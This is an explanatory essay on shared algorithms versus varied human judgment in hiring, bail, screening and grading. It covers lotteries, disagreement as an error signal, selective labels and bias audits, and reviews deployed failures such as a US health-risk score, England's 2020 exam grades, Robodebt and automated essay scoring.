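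Applicants have reasons to prefer either system. With a shared algorithm, anyone who gets one offer gets them all, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. With independent evaluation, strong applicants are more likely to get a job but less likely to get their first choice. Independent evaluation also gives a bigger advantage to people who can afford to apply widely. American students who applied to 15 or more colleges, for example, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Peng and Garg add that their model doesn't address racial or social biases that a shared algorithm might spread.

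### Combining the algorithms into one

Independent firms do well in this model because they collect more information, with 25 firms making 25 evaluations of each applicant. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture could use the same information by giving every firm the average of all the scores. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates competed for jobs, and the errors in each score were half as large as the typical differences in ability. The combined algorithm selected the best people because it let every firm use all the evaluations rather than only its own. Separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

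The main obstacle to combining algorithms is the work of producing all those evaluations. If one firm uses a personality test and another searches applicants' social media, a vendor combining the two would have to do both for every applicant, perhaps for little extra accuracy. If the separate evaluators are hiring managers, the vendor would have to ask all of them about every applicant, which Hedden and Raghavan admit might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Rival firms may also be unwilling to share what they know. As with panels of judges, combining algorithms does not remove the errors they share.

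Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. To find them, the firm has to gather information that the algorithm doesn't use.

They are more concerned that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If a good option has a few bad results early on, an algorithm that always picks whichever option looks best so far may never try it again. They prove that, over a long enough period, several groups that learn separately identify the better of two options more often than one group that shares all its results, because an unlucky start in one group doesn't mislead the others. Separate algorithms also did better in simulations of hiring, even though firms sharing an algorithm had to try a range of candidates because they couldn't all hire the same person. An algorithm that began with all the firms' information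 combined made the best hires.

### Deliberate randomness

Firms could also keep the shared algorithm and randomise some of its decisions. Suppose each of the five firms holds its own lottery, which gives applicants just below the cutoff a 20% chance of an interview. Such an applicant's chance of at least one interview rises from zero to 1 − .8⁵, or 67%. The lotteries have to be separate, because if the vendor held a single draw for all five firms, 80% of these applicants would still get no interview.

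Another option is to give the firms different models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews research showing that developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. The choice among them may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training. Distributing several of these models across firms could therefore vary the decisions with little loss of average accuracy.

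Besides Broome's point about respecting the claims of those who lose, *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* argues that randomness can interrupt two kinds of repeated rejection. One is rejection by many organisations at once. The other is rejection over time, when past disadvantage lowers a person's score and leads to further disadvantage.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that lotteries make most sense when people have equal claims, whereas job candidates differ in merit. Even if the fair chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger one would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin would. This is a good objection to an unweighted lottery, but a firm could run a weighted one that gives the candidates exactly those chances.

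If someone scores far below the cutoff because the algorithm doesn't measure what they are good at, a lottery among people near the cutoff won't help them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that organisations should judge people on different qualities, so that there are various routes to success. It uses an example from philosophy of a society in which the only good job is being a warrior and a single contest selects the warriors. Even if every child gets the same training, those who would have made excellent scribes have no way to succeed. This complaint applies even when the number of jobs is fixed, because it concerns which kinds of people can compete for them.

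The public may not welcome lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey of 357 crowdworkers about what to do when equally good models disagree. The disagreement did not affect how fair participants thought the models were, but they disliked both choosing between the models at random and using one model while ignoring the disagreement. They preferred to let a human decide, which would bring back the unplanned lottery in which the outcome depends on who handles the case.

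## Does removing variation make bias harder to find?

Removing variation makes bias harder to notice by accident but can make it easier to find through deliberate testing. When several people judge similar cases, their disagreements leave unplanned clues to bias. A single fixed algorithm leaves few such clues, but an investigator can run it on thousands of test cases, which is impossible with people. That advantage depends on access to the algorithm and knowledge of how the cases turned out.

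### Disagreement as a warning

If two underwriters quote different premiums for the same restaurant, their manager knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right premium. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how often such warnings appear. Suppose K advisers choose between two answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They are all right with probability p^K and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

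chance of disagreement = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If three advisers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 48% of cases and all be wrong in only 0.8%. When one adviser is wrong, at least one of the others gives a different answer 96% of the time. With a single adviser, the rate of disagreement is zero however often the adviser is wrong.

Norway's breast screening programme uses disagreement in this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the programme decides by consensus which women to call back. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings, which found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of these cases (23%), only one reader had marked the mammogram as suspicious. A single reader would have missed about half of those cases on average.

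The same figures show the limit of the method. Another 911 women had interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In 735 of these cases (81%), both readers had passed the mammogram. Some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time, so the readers may have been right in those cases. But if they did miss a visible tumour in any of the 735, no disagreement drew attention to it.

Most organisations don't collect second opinions, so they never see this kind of warning. The insurer in the noise audit had not been comparing its underwriters' quotes, so it would not have lost a warning by replacing the underwriters with a formula.

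A fixed algorithm can also give contradictory answers to related questions. If it gives a restaurant a 70% chance of making a claim and a 50% chance of making none, at least one figure must be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models. A model that outputs both a claim and its negation is wrong about one of them, so counting the contradictions that several models share gives a minimum for their shared error, even if nobody knows the right answers. The count misses errors that are consistent with one another, such as those of a formula that charges every restaurant $2,000 too little.

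### Agreement that looks like accuracy

People often treat consistency as a sign that a source is right. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), users saw ten answers that a language model had generated for the same prompt. One participant found them all similar, "which makes me feel like it's pretty reliable". But a model with a fixed misconception would repeat it in all ten answers. (Another participant drew the opposite lesson, and thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew.)

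*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies in a model's explanations can make people less likely to accept its wrong answers. If developers remove the inconsistencies but leave the errors, users may therefore accept more of its wrong answers.

Agreement between separate systems can mislead people too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the errors of ten LLM judges had an average correlation of .206, so even a unanimous vote was worth only about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training had errors correlated at .36 to .39, so retraining a judge did not provide an independent opinion. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human standard on the same 38 items of one test, far more than independent errors would produce, although some of those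 items may have been hard.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can recognise a source that is always wrong. Participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that students in a preliminary study got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer, some always argued for the wrong one, and some argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

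When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful adviser 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

These experiments show that people can miss a completely regular error, even when noticing it would have let them answer every question correctly by doing the opposite of what the adviser recommended. They don't show that consistency itself persuaded people, because no participant saw repeated answers to the same question.

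### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Disagreement between judges can also supply information about outcomes. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit another crime, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody finds out whether either would have happened. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem of selective labels, in which the data include outcomes only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. If an algorithm recommends releasing people whom judges jailed, nobody can use those people's records to check whether the recommendation was right.

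Random assignment of cases to judges solves part of this problem. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 do. The two groups are equivalent on average, so the lenient judge's 20 extra releases account for the 6 extra missed dates, a rate of 30% among the defendants the judges disagree about.

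Researchers can use the same two judges to test an algorithm. They start with the 80 people the lenient judge released and have the algorithm choose the 20 riskiest to jail. That leaves 60, as many as the strict judge released. If 3 of these 60 missed a court date, compared with 6 of the strict judge's 60, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 80.

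*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of comparison using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its algorithm predicted who would miss a court date, the only risk that state law let judges consider, and it selected people to jail more accurately than the stricter judges did. In a simulation covering all defendants, the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

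The simulation's figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, but a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit. The evidence about risky defendants whom judges released is firmer. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date. If judges had jailed all of these defendants, nobody could have checked the algorithm's rating of them.

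This research can identify bias in human judges as well as test an algorithm. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later study by Ashesh Rambachan, which estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' risk.

If one rule decided every case, researchers would have no lenient and strict judges to compare. Every defendant with a score above the cutoff would go to jail, so researchers could not check whether jail was necessary by looking at similar defendants who were released.

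Human variation helps only with the cases judges disagree about, though. If even the most lenient judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges provides no information about those defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the problem is harder when judges act on unrecorded information, and researchers may then only be able to narrow the answer to a range.

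Some methods fill in missing outcomes by assuming that if several decision-makers would consistently reject a case, it would have turned out badly. This is risky because if the decision-makers share a bias, the method adds their mistakes to the data as if they were real outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this approach but instead uses differences between decision-makers to recover the missing outcomes.

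### How noise can expose a bias

Selective labels affect many other decisions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, credit, medical testing, child welfare and policing. An employer, for instance, learns how well its employees work but not how well the applicants it rejected would have worked.

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) modelled what an algorithm learns from an employer's records. A recruiter chooses whom to interview from two equally common types of candidate. Type 1 candidates pass the interview with probability p₁, and Type 0 candidates with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter is biased towards Type 0, but moods and other random influences sometimes outweigh the bias, so the recruiter picks Type 1 with probability q, at most one half.

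The records show each candidate's type and whether the candidate passed. They don't distinguish people who failed the interview from people who never had one. An algorithm trained on these records will therefore predict:

success rate of Type 1 = q × p₁

success rate of Type 0 = (1 − q) × p₀

The employer then always picks the type with the higher prediction. This will be Type 1, the better type, if q × p₁ is greater than (1 − q) × p₀, which rearranges to:

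q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose 60% of Type 1 candidates and 30% of Type 0 candidates would pass. The threshold is then .3/.9, or one third.

| Recruiter picks Type 1 | Recruiter's success rate | Prediction for Type 1 | Prediction for Type 0 | Algorithm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 36% | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 24% | 18% | 60% |

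If a recruiter never picks Type 1 candidates, the records contain no evidence that they are any good, so the algorithm copies the bias exactly. If the recruiter picks them 20% of the time, the algorithm makes the bias worse, because it excludes some of the better candidates the recruiter had let in through inconsistency. At 40%, the records contain enough successful Type 1 candidates for the algorithm to reverse the bias.

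The more harmful a bias is, the less noise the algorithm needs in order to correct it. The noise threshold falls to 14% if only 10% of Type 0 candidates would pass, and rises to 45% if 50% would.

Algorithms are often checked by how closely their choices match past decisions, and here that check would favour the algorithm that copied the recruiter's bias. When the recruiter never picks Type 1, the algorithm's choices match the recruiter's perfectly, and they will also match any new records from the same recruiter. When the recruiter picks Type 1 in 40% of cases, the algorithm's choices match only 40% of the recruiter's.

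The threshold depends on counting people who never had an interview as failures, which is a questionable way to keep records. If the employer also records who had an interview, the engineer can compare pass rates among only those people. Even when the recruiter picks Type 1 only 20% of the time, this comparison will show that 60% of Type 1 candidates pass and only 30% of Type 0 candidates do. Given enough records, any amount of noise will reveal this difference, but no analysis can help if the recruiter never picks Type 1. Cowgill's warning about recruiters who are both biased and consistent is therefore better supported than the exact threshold.

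The noise also has to be unrelated to the candidates' quality. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. This employer has records of women at work, but only of the weaker applicants, so an algorithm trained on them will underrate women.

Biased scoring of outcomes causes a similar problem. In the example above, if interviewers wrongly fail more than half of the Type 1 candidates who deserve to pass, the algorithm will prefer Type 0 no matter how noisy the recruiter's decisions are.

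Evidence from one hiring experiment fits the model. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) found that an algorithm's largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently. But adopting an algorithm can end this advantage, because once the algorithm makes every choice, new records cover only the type of candidate it selects. If the other type improves later, the employer won't find out.

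### Questioning an algorithm

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms should nevertheless make discrimination easier to prove. People may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know. Statistics often can't settle the matter either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and twenty qualifications might be relevant, there are too few hires to tell whether it treated similar applicants differently.

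In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two of his studies. For the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés with black- or white-sounding names. They spent months collecting job advertisements, faxing résumés and waiting for calls. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, but this average did not show which firms were at fault. In the second study, he and other colleagues examined an algorithm used to allocate health care. He says this was equivalent to asking the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient.

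An investigator can examine an algorithm in two parts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call the program that scores people the "screener" and the program that produces it from past data the "trainer". The investigator can change one fact about an applicant, such as whether she finished high school, and see whether the screener's decision changes. The investigator can also examine the trainer to check which outcome the designers chose to predict and which past cases they used. An outsider can repeat the training, and if the resulting screener is much more accurate than the firm's, the firm was either careless or dishonest.

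Bias is also easier to correct in an algorithm than in people. Changing the software alters every later decision it makes, while Mullainathan notes that training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

Consistency also makes a bias easier to measure once outcomes are known. The claims adjusters in the earlier example underestimated claims by $2,000 on average, with noise of $10,000. The standard error of their average error over n claims is $10,000/√n, so the insurer would need about 100 settled claims before the bias was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The noise-free algorithm underestimated every claim by $6,000, which would be obvious after a handful of settled claims. A real algorithm's errors would vary more between cases, but removing the adjusters' random variation would still make bias easier to measure.

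Querying an algorithm can show how it treats people, but checking whether it treats them correctly requires other data. An insurer could easily find out how much its formula adds for a deep fryer, but it would need claims data to tell whether that is enough. The health care study likewise had to compare the algorithm's scores with information about how sick the patients were.

Removing race or sex from an algorithm's inputs doesn't rule out bias either, because the algorithm can use other facts closely related to them. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a test for "unjustified" disparities that applies to both people and algorithms. It would detect, for example, an employer that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended it. But investigators still need a good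 measure of who is similarly qualified, which selective labels can distort.

Algorithms with sharp cutoffs also create natural experiments. Suppose an insurer refuses every restaurant with a risk score of 70 or more. Restaurants that score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, so if many more of those at 70 close within a year, the refusal is probably the cause. The insurer can also compare the restaurants it accepted just below the cutoff. If those with fryers cost it far more than those without, the score understates the risk of fryers.

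However, this comparison covers only restaurants that score close to the cutoff of 70. It provides no information about claims from restaurants that score 90, because the insurer refuses all of those restaurants. By contrast, the lenient and strict judges in the bail example provided information about a fifth of all defendants. The comparison also fails if owners learn to push their scores just below 70, since the restaurants on either side will then differ in more than their scores.

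### Who can run the tests?

The two sides of this argument can both be right because they concern different ways of finding bias. A manager who sees two conflicting quotes can discover a problem without looking for one, whereas an auditor testing an algorithm has to suspect a problem, decide which groups or facts to examine, and get permission. Replacing people with an algorithm therefore helps an organisation find bias if it tests its decisions carefully, but one that relied on complaints and chance discoveries may end up knowing less than before.

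Outsiders depend even more on access, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and can't find out what the algorithm would have done if a single fact had been different. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They want firms to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it all available for testing. This is difficult for systems that retrain constantly, because firms may not keep enough information to reconstruct an earlier version. Mullainathan adds that regulators would need money and trained auditors. He wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked proper regulation.

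*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests changing the law to let journalists and researchers obtain algorithms' code. That would help, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code alone. Investigators also have to run it, and they need data on actual outcomes to judge the results.

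Even full access may not be enough if those outcomes don't exist. An auditor could submit a million invented Type 1 candidates to the algorithm trained on the decisions of Cowgill's perfectly consistent recruiter, and confirm that it rejects them all. The auditor still couldn't show that the rejections were mistakes, because no Type 1 candidate has ever had an interview. To find out, the employer would have to interview some real Type 1 candidates, perhaps chosen at random.

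## What have deployed systems shown?

In the best-documented failures, a system repeated one mistake across many similar cases, and routine accuracy checks often missed it. Other systems have improved on the people they replaced or assisted, although the best evidence comes from hiring experiments, not public services. Hardly any of the organisations had measured how much their staff disagreed before automating the work, so there is much more evidence about the systems' bias than about the noise in the earlier human decisions.

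The failures come from health care, school exams, welfare and essay scoring:

| System | Judgment it replaced | Systematic error | Number affected | Who noticed, and when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Choosing patients for extra care (variation unknown) | Scores too low for Black patients | Millions of patients | Outside researchers, after several years | Health records |
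| English exam grades, 2020 | Teachers' grades (more generous in some schools) | Grades too low for some strong students in average schools | Unknown | The regulator beforehand, students at once | Teachers' grades |
| Robodebt, Australia | Checks for overpaid benefits (variation unknown) | False debts for people with irregular earnings | About 433,000 people | Tribunals, during the scheme's four years | Individual appeals |
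| Texas essay scoring | Human marking (markers vary, by an unknown amount) | Disputed, possibly scores too low | Unknown; nearly 6,200 tests gained points in 2025 | School districts, within months | Human rescoring |
| Massachusetts essay scoring | Human marking (variation unknown) | Wrong scores after a technical fault | About 1,400 essays | A teacher, when preliminary results came out | Re-reading the essays |

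### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

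The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. If the hospital had selected patients so that both groups were equally sick at the cutoff, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

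The algorithm did not use race. The error was in its target. It predicted patients' medical costs, which the hospital used as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $12,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, so more accurate cost predictions can't remove this bias.

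The algorithm would have passed a routine accuracy check. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Both checks used the same wrong target as the algorithm, which was cost.

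Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by linking the scores to diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They then trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm rated highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
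| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms were reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients. But the share of selected patients who were Black was nearly twice as high with the algorithm that predicted illness as with the one that predicted total cost.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

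The study could not show whether the original algorithm was worse than the judgments it replaced, because it had no record of whom doctors would have chosen without it. Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

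An algorithm may be trained to predict the wrong thing wherever what matters is harder to record than something related to it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to policing algorithms that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where police look, and hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect their prejudices.

### Grades tied to a school's past results

In March 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which universities use to select students. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, describes what happened next in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

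The teachers' grades were generous, and more so in some schools than in others. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. There was no time to teach thousands of schools a common standard, so Ofqual used a formula, mainly to remove a form of level noise in which a student's grade depended on how optimistic the school was.

The formula predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject, based on the school's earlier results and adjusted for the new students' previous exam results. Exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' rankings. If the formula predicted no A* grades in chemistry at a school, the school's best chemistry student could not get one, however good she was.

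Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting earlier years, because no formula could make reliable predictions for so few people. Students in these small classes therefore benefited more from their teachers' optimism.

Before using the formula, Ofqual tested it on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and the test was a poor check of the formula's accuracy for unusual students. If exceptional students at average schools made up 2% of entries, the formula could be badly wrong about all of them and still place more than 90% of students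 within one grade.

Comparisons between social groups didn't reveal the problem either, because they didn't test whether a student who was much stronger than her schoolmates got the right grade. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at grades A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

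Ofqual had foreseen this risk. According to its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, it looked for such students before the A-level results came out and was particularly concerned about extremely able students at schools with more average intakes.

The results came out on 13 August and caused widespread distress. Four days later the authorities abandoned the formula as the sole basis for grades (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's. This brought back the differences between schools. It also meant that no student got less than the teachers' grade, so the share of A* grades at A level would be at least the 13.9% that Ofqual had considered implausible.

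Nobody can count how many students the formula wrongly marked down, because the students never took the exams. The teachers' grades are a poor standard for judging the formula because they were too generous overall.

### Debts based on average income

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated much of the work of deciding whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government introduced the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which treats a person's annual income as if they had earned it evenly through the year.

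Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in total, even though she owes nothing.

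In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains that averaging was flawed because many people on benefits don't work regular full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven incomes within a tax year, because it doesn't match the academic year.

According to *Accountability and justice*, an inquiry report that called for the Royal Commission, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. That is an average of about A$4,000 per person. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

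Some people recognised the error while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual appeals and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. The government still kept the scheme until 2019. The Royal Commission later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

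Robodebt involved no machine learning, and officials could have exposed its main flaw simply by comparing a sample of the calculated debts with payslips. In her preface to the Commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

### Essay scoring in Texas and Massachusetts

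Texas began using computers to score most of the written answers in its state tests in December 2023. The scoring programs learn from thousands of answers that people have graded. The Texas Education Agency sends at least a quarter of the answers to human scorers, partly to monitor the computer's scores. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide for Texas schools, explains that unusual answers, such as those in another language or copied from the reading passage, go to people. An ordinary-looking answer that the computer scores too low might not be sent to a person.

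School superintendents soon complained about the number of zeros. In Dallas, 45% to 50% of students, depending on their grade, got no points for their written answers, according to the city's superintendent (NBC DFW). But the test had also been redesigned in 2023, after which students could get a zero for an answer without any coherent structure or evidence (Texas Tribune, 2024). The agency also attributed the difference in scores to the number of students retaking the test.

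Districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the results:

| Sent for rescoring | Number | Share that gained points |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | About 450 tests | 85% |
| All Texas, 2025 (by late July) | About 21,600 tests | 28% |

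These percentages don't measure how biased the computer was. Districts chose which tests to send and paid a $50 fee only if the score stayed the same, so they had a reason to pick tests that looked too low. Rescoring also could not lower a score. If the computer and the human rescorers were equally strict on average but disagreed about 56% of tests, half in each direction, 28% of scores would rise and none would fall, which matches the statewide result without any bias. The agency also said that people had originally scored some of the answers sent for rescoring.

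Noise is a less convincing explanation for the third-grade results. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, rescoring a random sample could raise at most half the scores. In Dallas, 85% of scores rose, and nearly 40% of tests gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. The districts chose which tests to rescore, which could explain part of this, but such large changes in young children's scores called for an investigation.

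In July 2025 a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the computer and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true of any single essay, but rescoring a large random sample, with scores allowed to rise or fall, would at least show whether the computer was harsher than people on average.

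In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported a later correction to Texas exam scores that did not involve the scoring program. Experts had reviewed brief typed answers, such as a number or phrase, on more than 1.6 million exams and raised 1.7% of the scores. That is about 27,000 exams, more than four times as many as had gained points by late July through the 2025 rescoring requests.

The Massachusetts error is smaller but much better established. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a temporary technical issue caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts. (The state's education department described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.)

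A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July 2025, when districts could check preliminary results. A summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that one essay's score changed from 0 to 6 out of 7 when a person reread it. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, checked random batches of others and resolved the problem by early August. The routine review caught the error because a teacher could read the essay and see that a zero was clearly wrong.

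### Two successes in hiring

Cowgill's hiring experiment took place at a large multinational company where human screeners chose which applicants for software engineering jobs to interview. An algorithm trained on four years of applications scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of a job offer was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the usual screeners decided whether to interview the other half. The interviewers didn't know which candidates the algorithm had chosen.

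When the screeners decided, about 50% of the approved candidates got interviews. When interviews were automatic, about 80% did, and the other 20% had withdrawn. Cowgill compared the two groups to find out how well the extra candidates did. Suppose each group has 100 candidates, and the automatic group gets 30 more interviews and 11 more job offers. The success rate of the candidates the screeners would have rejected is 11/30, or about 37%, which is the rate in the experiment. This calculation doesn't require knowing which candidates in the automatic group the screeners would have rejected.

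These extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept one. Those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judged partly by how many lines of code they added and deleted. The gains came from less traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral.

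The algorithm did well despite a questionable target. It predicted past job offers, so it counted people whom screeners had never interviewed as failures. In Cowgill's theoretical model, such a target can still work if the screeners were inconsistent enough. Most of the benefit came from weighting a few facts better. A simple linear formula could reproduce 70% to 90% of it, although finding the right weights may have required the more complex algorithm.

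Cowgill's 2020 draft has placeholders instead of numbers in several comparisons, and its section on the role of noise is only a heading. The draft therefore gives no detailed results for its finding that the algorithm gained most from candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently. Cowgill's CV from May 2026 doesn't list the paper among selected publications, papers under review or work in progress. The experiment covered only one job at one company and didn't measure how much the screeners disagreed about the same résumé.

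Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) ran field experiments on AI in hiring. Evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones, but the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores. The tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI. These results are evidence of reduced disparity but not of reduced noise, and the AI assisted the evaluators instead of replacing them.

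Neither the New York bail study described earlier nor the US sentencing guidelines is an example of a public system that reduced both inconsistency and disparity. The bail study had promising results, but it simulated decisions using past records. The guidelines reduced differences between judges in real courts, but they were rules for judges to apply, and that result doesn't show whether they reduced disparities between groups of defendants.

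### Where the errors were, and who found them

The remedy depends on where the error is. The health-risk score needed a different target, and more records of past costs would not have helped. Robodebt lacked essential data on people's earnings in each fortnight and filled the gap with a false assumption. The English grading formula had a reasonable target, but it limited the grades individual students could get based on their school's past results. Ofqual needed a way to make exceptions for unusual students.

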